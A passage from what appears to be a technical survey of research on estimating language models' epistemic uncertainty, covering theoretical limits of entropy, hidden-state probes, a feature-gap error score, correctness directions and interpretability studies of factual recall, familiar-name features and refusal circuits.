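$$P\big(\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p) \le -\ln\gamma \;\big|\; H(p)\le\delta\big) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\bar L}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,P(H(p)\le\delta)}$$

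For example, an entropy of at most 0.325 nats means the top answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.1, so the loss is at least 2.30 nats. With an average loss of 0.3 nats, such errors can occur on at most 13% of all questions. If 80% of the questions have entropies this low, the top answer is right on at least 84% of those, and their epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.105 nats.

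The same argument applies to ensembles. The mutual information of an ensemble can't exceed the entropy of its average prediction, so high mutual information implies high entropy. When only one answer is right, high entropy implies high epistemic uncertainty.

### Why the output alone can't identify missing knowledge

The first theorem no longer applies when several answers may be right. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of $p$ alone can then identify the epistemic uncertainty. For any model distribution $p$ over $K$ answers, the true distribution might be $p$ itself, in which case the KL divergence is zero. Alternatively, only the model's least likely answer might be right, in which case the divergence is $-\ln(\min_i p_i)$, which is at least $\ln K$. Any score computed from $p$ is the same in both cases.

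For the model with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the two possibilities are 0 and 3.0 nats. Ensembles are no more reliable, because mutual information can be at its highest while the average prediction is exactly right, as with the two certain models and the coin toss.

The theorem covers what could happen if nothing restricts $p^*$. Across real questions, entropy and missing knowledge can still be correlated, and sometimes they clearly are. On MAQA\*, entropy ranked the questions much better for Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model than for the 27-billion-parameter version. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the small model often lacks the relevant knowledge and produces arbitrary answers, which results in high entropy.

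The proof covers functions of $p$, and hidden states contain more information than $p$. But a similar argument applies to them. The true distribution can vary while the whole network stays fixed, so hidden states can't identify epistemic uncertainty in the worst case either. They could still help by capturing regularities across questions. For instance, the wording "name one of" suggests that several answers are right, and a hidden state can record this even if the output probabilities don't reveal it.

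### Probes on questions with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues tested whether hidden states help in practice by training linear and nonlinear probes to predict $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$ from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, each with and without instruction tuning. For comparison, they calculated semantic entropy, which groups 30 sampled answers by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups, and the mutual information of an ensemble of the three models.

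The test statistic is concordance, the chance that the question with the higher score in a pair also has the higher KL divergence. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranges across the six models were:

| Measure | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
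| Ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every measure did much worse when several answers were right. The ensemble was the most consistent measure on TriviaQA but did no better than chance on MAQA\*. Iterative prompting, a 2024 method that tests whether a suggested answer changes the model's own, scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA\*. The hint test of Ahdritz and colleagues relies on a similar idea, so it may also do poorly on such questions.

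Tomov and colleagues conclude that the hidden states "contain no additional signal" about epistemic uncertainty beyond what the output provides. Their results don't quite support this. On MAQA\*, the linear probe beat semantic entropy for all six models, by 0.04 to 0.07. On TriviaQA, it lost to semantic entropy for five of the six, often by a wide margin, so the probe's advantage appeared only when questions had several right answers. The comparison was mixed on AmbigQA\*, where the nonlinear probe did better than semantic entropy for the three instruction-tuned models but worse for two of the other three.

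The probes also had little training data. With three-fold cross-validation, each MAQA\* probe trained on about 312 questions, while a single hidden state contains thousands of numbers. Small training sets can't fully explain the low scores, because the AmbigQA\* probes had more training questions than the TriviaQA probes and still scored lower. Tomov and colleagues tried every layer and saw no substantial difference when they used the outputs of attention or feed-forward parts, but they tested only one token position. A model may not retrieve the relevant facts until it starts to write an answer, and a better probe might find information that these missed.

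None of this means that the linear probes on MAQA\* detected missing knowledge. Unlike semantic entropy, they could learn from the labels which kinds of question tend to have a high KL divergence, and the divergence depends on more than knowledge. To avoid infinite values, Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any right answer that the model never gives in 30 samples. Applied to the fire triangle, this leads to some odd comparisons:

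| The model's answers | Share that are right | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, fuel and oxygen equally often | 100% | 0.004 |
| Three right and three wrong answers equally often | 50% | 0.70 |
| Always "heat" | 100% | 1.90 |
| Always the same wrong answer | 0% | 3.51 |

A model that always answers "heat" may have learned all three components, yet it counts as more uncertain than a model that is wrong half the time. Tomov and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models gave just one answer to most questions, so for these models the label mixes lack of knowledge with a tendency to repeat one answer. A probe may therefore predict the label poorly because it fails to predict that tendency.

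TriviaQA is also an imperfect comparison. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) estimate in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous. TriviaQA also differs from MAQA\* in subject matter and style, which could affect the scores. But differences between the datasets probably don't fully explain the result for output-based measures, because *Why Don't You Know?* found a similar drop with matched versions of each question. The drop was largest for confidence that the models stated in words, whose average PRR fell from 0.61 to 0.26. The study left out methods that use hidden states, so it is still unclear how much the datasets explain the result for those methods.

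### How both results can hold

The probes in the two studies had different tasks. In Ahdritz and colleagues' data, the small model is always unsure, so a probe only has to recognize whether the text allows one continuation or many. Detecting that a surname or a year comes next may be enough. If only one continuation is right and the model is unsure, the uncertainty must be epistemic, as Tomov and colleagues' first theorem confirms.

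Nearly every question in MAQA\* has several right answers, so recognizing this helps a probe little. The probe has to estimate how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in Wikipedia, which depends on which answers the model knows, how often it gives each one and how often Wikipedia mentions them.

So the first probes' success is better evidence that models represent $H(p^*)$, the variety of acceptable continuations, than that they represent their own ignorance. An estimate of $H(p^*)$ can still reveal missing knowledge when combined with the model's entropy, since high entropy where little variety is possible is a sign of ignorance. Ahdritz and colleagues' summary, that language models "know what is *knowable*", fits this reading well, but it is a weaker claim than their suggestion that models natively encode epistemic uncertainty.

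They tried to build a cleaner test from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some prompts had one right answer, such as "Stockholm is located in", and others reversed the relation so that several answers were right, as in "Sweden is home to". The test would have made a larger model unnecessary, but they couldn't produce prompts that were diverse enough or get the models to respond to them as intended.

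Later work on AmbigQA supports the distinction between detecting variety and detecting ignorance. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, taken at the last token of its answer, to predict whether a question was ambiguous. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.73 with a middle layer and 0.71 with the last layer, while measures based on the output reached only 0.54 or 0.55. The hidden states contained information about ambiguity that the usual uncertainty scores did not capture. This advantage may be specific to AmbigQA. On TriviaQA the hidden-state classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.56, no better than the output measures, and on a small set of yes/no questions with conflicting evidence they scored 0.49 and 0.60.

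Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found that uncertainty scores predicted errors well on unambiguous questions and only weakly on ambiguous ones. Giving an error predictor information about ambiguity improved its PRR, in some cases by more than 0.10. We would expect this if entropy is informative only when we know how much answers can legitimately vary.

If ambiguity and ignorance shared one representation, a probe for the first should also work for the second. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tested this by training probes on ambiguity labels for 1,000 AmbigQA questions and using them to distinguish confident from unconfident answers. The ambiguity probes improved on the original probes in 8 of 12 settings, and where the AUROC fell, it often fell sharply. Probes trained on artificially induced epistemic uncertainty, for example by making a model unlearn facts, improved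 in 11 of 12. The difference is small for 12 settings, but it suggests that models represent ambiguity and ignorance separately.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues come closest to following up on the larger-model experiment. They trained similar linear probes, but to predict the KL divergence from a larger reference model, which measures how much knowledge is missing and not just whether any is. For the larger public models they tested, disagreement between separately trained models predicted this divergence better than either the probe or entropy. They trained each probe on only about 1,500 text positions, so more data might narrow the gap.

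The two tests use different text and different references, which may explain why this result differs from the ensemble's failure on MAQA\*. Web text has many places where only one continuation is right, and disagreement between models in those places is a good sign that some of them lack the relevant knowledge. The reference in this test is also another language model, so the comparison can't detect gaps in knowledge that the reference shares with the ensemble.

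Most epistemic uncertainty appears to be ignorance that the models share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolate that even for models with a trillion parameters, disagreement would reveal only 13% to 33% of the epistemic uncertainty, depending on the model family. Ensembles that take less compute to train would reveal less. If the members share the first half of their training and then continue separately, they disagree about 63% less than fully independent models do.

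## Predicting wrong answers from hidden states

Most researchers who look for uncertainty in hidden states grade a model's answers as right or wrong and train a probe to predict the grade, instead of estimating $p^*$. This is a reasonable substitute for questions with one right answer, where the epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln p(\text{correct})$ and $p(\text{correct})$ is the probability that a sampled answer is right. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 1/2, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats.

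A right answer guarantees much less about a model's epistemic uncertainty than a wrong answer does. If the correct answer is "Sweden", a model that gives "Sweden" 0.50 and "Norway" 0.45 gets the same grade as one that gives "Sweden" 0.99, although their divergences from the truth are 0.693 and 0.01 nats. Swapping the first model's two probabilities makes its answer wrong but raises its divergence only to 0.80 nats. Grades are therefore noisy labels of epistemic uncertainty on single questions, though over many questions the wrong answers should usually have higher epistemic uncertainty.

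Grades are a poor measure of what a model knows when a question has several right answers. A model that always names heat as a component of the fire triangle gets full marks even if it has never learned about fuel and oxygen. A model that guesses at random among four options is also right a quarter of the time. Documents in the prompt can affect grades too. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* found that misleading text often led models to give wrong answers confidently. A model may have understood such a text correctly, in which case the grade mostly reflects the quality of the text.

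### The feature-gap score

Bakman and colleagues tested their account on questions about a supplied document. They had no ideal model to compare with, so they reasoned that current models probably fall short on three features. Context reliance means using the document instead of remembered facts, context comprehension means finding the relevant information in it, and honesty means not stating falsehoods on purpose. They ignored features like grammar, where the gap between current models and an ideal one should be negligible.

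To find a direction for each feature, they ran the model twice over the same answer with contrasting prompts:

| Feature | Prompt | Contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Context reliance | Use only the document | Ignore the document and use your own knowledge |
| Context comprehension | The document with the right answer appended | The document alone |
| Honesty | Be honest and don't lie | Be a liar and give false information |

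The rest of the method has four steps:

1. At every layer, subtract the hidden states of one run from those of the other, for each labeled example.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main direction of variation in a set of vectors, to these differences. The result is the feature's direction $v_i$ at that layer.
3. Average the hidden states over the tokens of an answer and take the dot product with $v_i$. This gives the feature's strength $\alpha_i$. For each feature, keep the layer where $\alpha_i$ has the highest PRR on the labeled answers.
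4. Fit three weights $w_i$ so that $\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\alpha_i$ predicts whether an answer is correct.

All of this used 256 labeled answers. Computing the score at test time requires no sampling or extra runs, because the model already computed the hidden states while writing the answer.

### Results on three datasets

Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1,000 questions from Qasper (about scientific papers), HotpotQA (which requires combining Wikipedia passages) and NarrativeQA (about long stories). A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers. The table gives PRRs multiplied by 100. "Best rival" is the highest score among the other methods, which included entropy, comparisons of sampled answers and ordinary probes.

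| Model and dataset | Feature-gap score | Best rival | Best single feature | Three random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qasper | 64.9 | 59.9 | 62.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 66.6 | 53.5 | 66.8 | 29.5 |
| Llama, NarrativeQA | 59.7 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 17.4 |
| Mistral, Qasper | 59.7 | 54.9 | 60.7 | 11.1 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 54.2 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 24.4 |
| Mistral, NarrativeQA | 38.5 | 55.5 | 37.3 | 7.6 |
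| Qwen, Qasper | 58.5 | 59.1 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 62.6 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 4.3 |
| Qwen, NarrativeQA | 51.0 | 48.5 | 56.9 | 6.1 |

The score had the highest PRR in six of the nine settings and tied for it in a seventh. Its lead was smaller by AUROC, where it came first in only four settings. On Qasper with Llama, for example, its AUROC was 0.753, against 0.747 for SAPLMA, a probe that predicts correctness from the whole hidden state. SAPLMA was trained on the same 256 answers, which are very few for an input of thousands of numbers, so more labels might reverse the order. The methods that compare sampled answers had only five samples per question. The score transferred better than SAPLMA when Bakman and colleagues trained both on one dataset and tested them on another, as expected of a method that fits only three weights.

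It also performs much worse with fewer labels. With 64 labels instead of 256, its PRR on Qasper fell from 58.5 to 41.1 for Qwen and from 59.5 to 38.3 for Mistral. Both 64-label scores are lower than those of SAR, a sampling method that uses no labels, which scored 45.1 for Qwen and 54.9 for Mistral on the same questions.

The method clearly failed only with Mistral on NarrativeQA. Bakman and colleagues attribute this to the length of the stories, since 13.3% of the inputs exceed Mistral's limit of 32,000 tokens. Length can't be the whole explanation, because SAPLMA scored 53.8 with the same model and stories. Mistral's hidden states therefore did contain information about its errors, and the three chosen directions missed much of it.

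Combining the features adds little. The combined score beats the best single feature by 0.6 points on average, and in four settings it is worse. This comparison somewhat favors the single features, since picking the best one requires knowing the test results. If each feature covered a different part of the gap, the combination should clearly beat any one of them, so the features may overlap heavily or all track some common correlate of wrong answers. Bakman and colleagues see stability as the benefit of combining, because the best feature changes between settings. Honesty was best in five settings, comprehension in three and context reliance in one. Context reliance even had a negative PRR, −16.9, for Llama on NarrativeQA.

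### Why the support for the theory is indirect

Random directions scored 34.5 on Qasper with Llama, higher than entropy's 29.1. They do so well because the method still chooses the best layer and fits the weights to the labels, which turns any three directions into a small error predictor. The chosen features score much higher than random directions, so they contain some meaningful information, but it is still an open question whether they represent gaps.

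The method substitutes $w_i\alpha_i$ for the unknown ideal strength $\beta_i$, so it never compares the model with an ideal one. Suppose the ideal strength of comprehension is 3. An answer with a strength of 1 has a gap of 2, and an answer with a strength of 3 has no gap. If $\beta_i$ is instead set to three times $\alpha_i$, the gaps are 2 and 6, so the answer with better comprehension appears further from the ideal. For any multiple other than 1, the gap grows with the strength of the feature.

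The method avoids this problem by adding signed terms, whereas the theory requires the length of a vector. If the fitted coefficient on comprehension is negative, the score falls as comprehension rises, as it should. But any three coefficients can be written as $w_i - 1$, so no fit could have contradicted the assumption about the ideal model. Assuming a constant ideal strength for each feature would give the same kind of score and match the theory better, but this experiment wouldn't test that assumption either.

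The experiment shows that three directions chosen for their meaning predict errors better than random directions, and often better than a general probe. But they may predict errors for reasons other than their intended meanings. The comprehension prompts append the right answer, which matches the model's answer only when the model is right, so the resulting direction may separate right from wrong answers for reasons that have little to do with reading. The honesty direction is an odd choice for detecting missing knowledge, since a model that lies has the knowledge it withholds.

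### A direct test

A researcher could measure the gap by supplying the missing fact:

1. Collect questions with one right answer. Some should concern events after the model's training ended, so that it lacks the facts, and others should be ones it answers reliably.
2. Run the model on each question alone, with a sentence that states the fact, and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.
3. Record the hidden states where the model predicts the answer. From the states of each run with an added sentence, subtract those of the run with the question alone.
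4. Check whether the size of the difference predicts the KL divergence between the answers with and without the fact, and whether the irrelevant sentence produces a similar difference.
5. Split the difference into candidate features. Add these one at a time to the run without the fact, and measure how much of the divergence each removes.

The model that gives "Sweden" 0.50, "Norway" 0.45 and "Finland" 0.05 might change these to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 after reading the fact, and to 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05 after reading a sentence about the price of copper. The KL divergences are 0.61 nats for the fact and less than 0.001 for the copper sentence. If the hidden state moves by 12 units with the fact and 9 with the copper sentence, most of the distance reflects the extra text, so the plain distance is a poor measure of missing knowledge. If it moves by 12 and 1, the feature-gap account looks much more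 plausible.

The final hidden states of two runs determine both predictions, so some formula based on those states always gives the exact KL divergence between the predictions. The informative questions are therefore whether the plain distance between the states predicts the divergence well enough, whether differences at earlier layers also predict it, and whether a few features with clear meanings account for most of it. Comparing the distance with $-\ln p(\text{correct})$ in the run without the fact would also help, because this quantity doesn't depend on how the model responds to the added sentence.

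Two more controls seem necessary. A sentence that places a different lake in Sweden would show how much of the change comes from the word "Sweden" appearing in the prompt. The second control is a sentence that wrongly places Vänern in Finland. If it moves the hidden state just as far and along the same features, the distance measures a change of answer rather than missing knowledge.

Bakman and colleagues' comprehension prompts come close to this design, since one of the two runs includes the right answer. But their method keeps only the direction that the differences between runs share and discards the size of the difference for each question, which is the quantity the theory is about. Even if the test succeeded, a user who could supply the missing fact would not need an uncertainty score. To be useful, a score has to predict the difference from the run without the fact.

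### Is there a direction for correctness?

A simpler approach is to find one direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question with a candidate answer and recorded the hidden state at the last token, from a layer a little past the middle of the network. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average state for the wrong candidates from the state for the right one, then averaged these differences to get the direction. To answer a new question, they chose the candidate whose state extended furthest in this direction.

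On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 41% to 61%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 29% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs show.

This conclusion depends on the baseline Armstrong and colleagues used. They scored each candidate answer by the probability the model gave its text, so the options never appeared together in a prompt. A model that does badly on this test may still pick the right answer from a list of lettered options, but the comparison didn't include that format. The results therefore don't show that the model is unable to express what the direction reveals.

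The TruthfulQA result is also hard to interpret because the wrong answers are popular myths and the right ones often deny them. A direction fitted to 50 examples could therefore track whether an answer is phrased as a denial rather than whether it is true.

The experiments give little reason to expect a general correctness direction. The direction from ARC-Challenge lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to a text. When a model wrote five answers to each TriviaQA question, using the direction to pick among them gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for taking the model's most probable answer. A perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7%. The TriviaQA test matters most for uncertainty because the candidate answers came from the model rather than an examiner.

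Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that probes for predicting errors work best on the exact tokens of the answer, and that they transfer only between tasks that need similar skills. This limited transfer is easier to explain if the probes detect many task-specific cues for errors than if they detect one feature that represents missing knowledge.

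### What hidden states add to simpler predictors

To show that hidden states contain extra information, a probe has to beat predictors that don't use them. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) tests an elaborate method, a plain probe and the output probability on the same questions.

The method fits Bayesian linear regressions that predict how each neuron (one coordinate of the hidden state) changes from one layer to the next. One set is fitted to questions the model answered correctly and another to questions it got wrong. For a new question, the method checks which set better predicts the actual changes. Suppose the regression for right answers predicts a change of 0.2 in some neuron, the one for wrong answers predicts 0.5, and both predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1. An actual change of 0.25 is then about 20 times as likely under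 the regression for right answers as under the one for wrong answers. A final sparse regression combines the logarithms of many such likelihood ratios to predict whether the answer is correct.

The AUROCs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
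| With a plain probe added | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
| With the best Bayesian version added | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.796 | 0.770 |

The Bayesian part improves on the plain probe by less than 0.001 for every model. The name can also mislead, because the method's posterior distributions are over the weights of the small regressions, not those of the language model. The final score is therefore another predictor of right and wrong answers, not an estimate of disagreement among plausible language models.

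The plain probe adds 0.18 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.002 for Llama. On TriviaQA, where the model wrote an answer and then judged it, a sparse probe on the hidden states reached 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. Tomov and colleagues' probes usually did worse than semantic entropy on TriviaQA, but they used the state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The difference suggests that much of the information about an error appears only after the model has written an answer.

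*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states improve error prediction when added to a combination of output signals. On multiple-choice questions, they raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, although hidden states did very well on their own. Knowing which identifier the question was about was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.98 with Qwen, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the identifier.

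Information about the question can also explain a probe's high score in other studies. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), accuracy ranged from 20% to 62% depending on the category of question. A probe on the hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best predictor that used only properties of the prompt, such as its category. On questions about obscure subjects, the probe did 2.5 points worse than that predictor. Both differences are smaller than the typical variation between test splits. So the probe mostly detected how hard the question was, which anyone could have estimated from the category without access to the model.

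Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested the same possibility by training probes to predict whether model A would answer a question correctly, using either A's own hidden states or another model's. On standard tests, both kinds of probe did about equally well. The other model's hidden states can't contain information about knowledge gaps unique to A, so the probes must have relied largely on something about the question. Ashuach and colleagues suspect that another model's hidden states work because models tend to get the same questions right. Questions that one model answers correctly and another doesn't would therefore make a sharper test.

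Another way to separate ignorance from difficulty is to make a model unsure about easy questions. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* alters a model to do this, trains a linear probe on the altered model's hidden states, and then uses the probe on the original model with hard questions. Because the training questions are easy, obscure subjects can't explain their labels. But altering the weights also changes the hidden states, and the probe may learn to recognize side effects of the alteration.

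### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Probes usually leave the model unchanged. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) instead trained ten open-weight models, each together with a linear probe on top, to predict how well the original model would do on multiple-choice questions before it answered them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

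The training target was the probability that the original model gives to the right option. This is better than a grade of right or wrong because, when only one option is right, the negative logarithm of that probability is exactly the epistemic uncertainty. If a model can learn to detect gaps in its own knowledge, this training should encourage it to do so.

Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with this probability ($r = 0.04$). Afterwards, the correlation on new topics was 0.73. Yax and colleagues then examined what the trained confidence was tracking, by comparing it with the consistency of the model's answers:

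$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options. Consistency is just entropy turned around, so that 1 means the model always gives the same answer and 0 means it spreads its probability evenly. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. Confidence also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

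Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test used problems whose difficulty fell between the levels used in training, while the medical test covered new fields, such as ophthalmology. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medical questions. Across all 38,581 test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data, with a correlation of 0.49. This leaves a lot of variation unexplained, and arithmetic and medicine also differ in other ways, but the pattern held for every training set.

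Accuracy tracking is comparable to what an outside observer could do after watching the model answer many similar questions. It records how well the model does on certain kinds of question, and an observer who knew this could predict errors without detecting any particular gap in the model's knowledge. Consistency tracking uses the model's own state and works on any topic, but it carries the same information as entropy, so it misses confident errors.

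A second experiment placed the probe in the middle of the network instead of at the end. The trained confidence still tracked consistency, but it tracked accuracy much less closely. The middle layers therefore carry information about how consistent the answer will be well before the model computes its output probabilities.

Yax and colleagues suggest that confident errors may be undetectable from a model's internal states. They tested only fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger models might do better. But Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a similar limit without retraining the models. Standard detectors failed on one class of false answers, whose hidden states largely overlapped with those for true answers, while detection was reliable for another class, whose hidden states formed distinct clusters.

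## What happens inside a model when it lacks a fact

Cheang and colleagues studied two classes of false answers, and detectors worked on only one of them. How a model correctly recalls a fact helps explain why.

### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, short prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next token should be "Apple". Recall happened in three steps:

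1. In the early layers, the feed-forward parts add information about the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name.
2. Attention carries information from the rest of the prompt, which specifies the relation ("is owned by"), to the prompt's last token.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last token extracts the requested attribute from the subject's hidden state.

In the lake example, the state at the end of "Vänern" would come to represent Sweden, fresh water and perhaps some nearby towns, and "in the country of" would determine which of these the model extracts.

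Geva and colleagues studied the first step by multiplying the subject's hidden state by the unembedding matrix, as if it were a final state, and looking at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, almost half of these tokens were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man" they included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward layers early in GPT-2 reduced the share of such words by about 88%, while switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%.

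For the other steps, they prevented the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%, with the effect at earlier layers. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, the answer was the highest-scoring token in at least one attention layer's output at the last position. The same token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention selected an attribute rather than just copying the most prominent one.

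Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their results don't show directly what happens when a fact is missing. But each step they identified is a possible place to look for signs of a missing fact. The subject's state may gain few attributes, or many attributes but not the requested one. Attention may fail to extract an attribute that is there. The pathway may also work normally and deliver a false attribute, in which case there may be nothing unusual to find.

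### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could detect early in this pathway that it lacks a fact if it had a feature for names it doesn't recognize. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in Llama 3.1 8B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

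They then applied sparse autoencoders to the hidden state at the last token of each name. Every dictionary entry $j$ received a score

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names on which the entry is active. An entry that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find a general feature, they took each entry's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the entry for which this was highest. They found a "known" entry in the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

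In the smaller Gemma model, the "known" entry was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", while the "unknown" entry was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and on "20 Angry Men". The "unknown" entry was also active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", which suggests it responds to how familiar the string of letters is. The best entries were in the middle layers. Grading names by the model's own answers is better than grading by fame, but the two are hard to separate because a model mostly has knowledge about names that appear often in text.

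Steering showed that the features affect behavior. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, it refused to answer some of them. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse nearly all of them, and altering the weights so that no part of the network could write to that direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were very large, around twice the length of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models.

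The features that produce refusals seem to represent whether a name is familiar, rather than just a habit of declining to answer. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before the fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to decline, so the base model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning apparently made use of this distinction.

The features also affect recall. Attention layers are made up of separate units called heads, and some of the heads that extract attributes paid less attention to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names. A model therefore seems to extract less from a name it doesn't recognize.

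However, these features describe the subject rather than the particular fact being asked for. A model may be able to name the country Vänern is in but not give the lake's depth, and if the name comes first in both questions, the hidden state at the end of the name is the same. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names for which the model got only one attribute right, which excluded many of the cases where the subject is familiar but the model can't supply the requested fact.

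A separate search covered the token just before the answer, by which point the model has read the whole question. One entry in a small Gemma chat model distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary web text, this entry is active on passages about things nobody has disclosed or established, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The model may also apply a general concept of the unknown to gaps in its own knowledge, but the entry could instead be responding to questions that people often leave unanswered.

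### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and causes the model to refuse. When a question is about a familiar subject, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and answers become active and suppress the refusal. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate them, so the model declines to say which sport he plays.

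Anthropic tested this by intervening on the features. Activating the "known answer" features quite consistently made the model generate the claim that Michael Batkin plays chess. Inhibiting the "can't answer" or "unknown name" features had the same effect.

Refusing by default neatly solves the problem that absent features are hard to detect. In a chat, nearly every factual question the model can answer should activate a "known answer" feature. The refusal stays on unless such a feature suppresses it, so a missing fact produces an active signal without anyone having to specify which fact it is.

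The refusal circuit fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. The features for known names then suppress the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The features for known names were weakly active, and strongly inhibiting them eventually made the model decline. So this circuit detects unfamiliar subjects better than missing facts, and it is least useful when the model lacks a fact about someone famous.

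The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

### Errors with and without an association

Cheang and colleagues studied errors about familiar subjects on a larger scale. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use this association to write that Obama studied in Chicago, which they count as correct, or that he was born there, which is false. (Obama taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but the example works equally well with teaching.) They call the false claim about his birthplace an associated hallucination. A model that knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may write that she was born in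 Portland. They call this an unassociated hallucination, because the answer doesn't rely on anything the model learned about her.

The experiments themselves used 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the person's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

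$$\mathrm{JS}(p, p') = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p + p')$$

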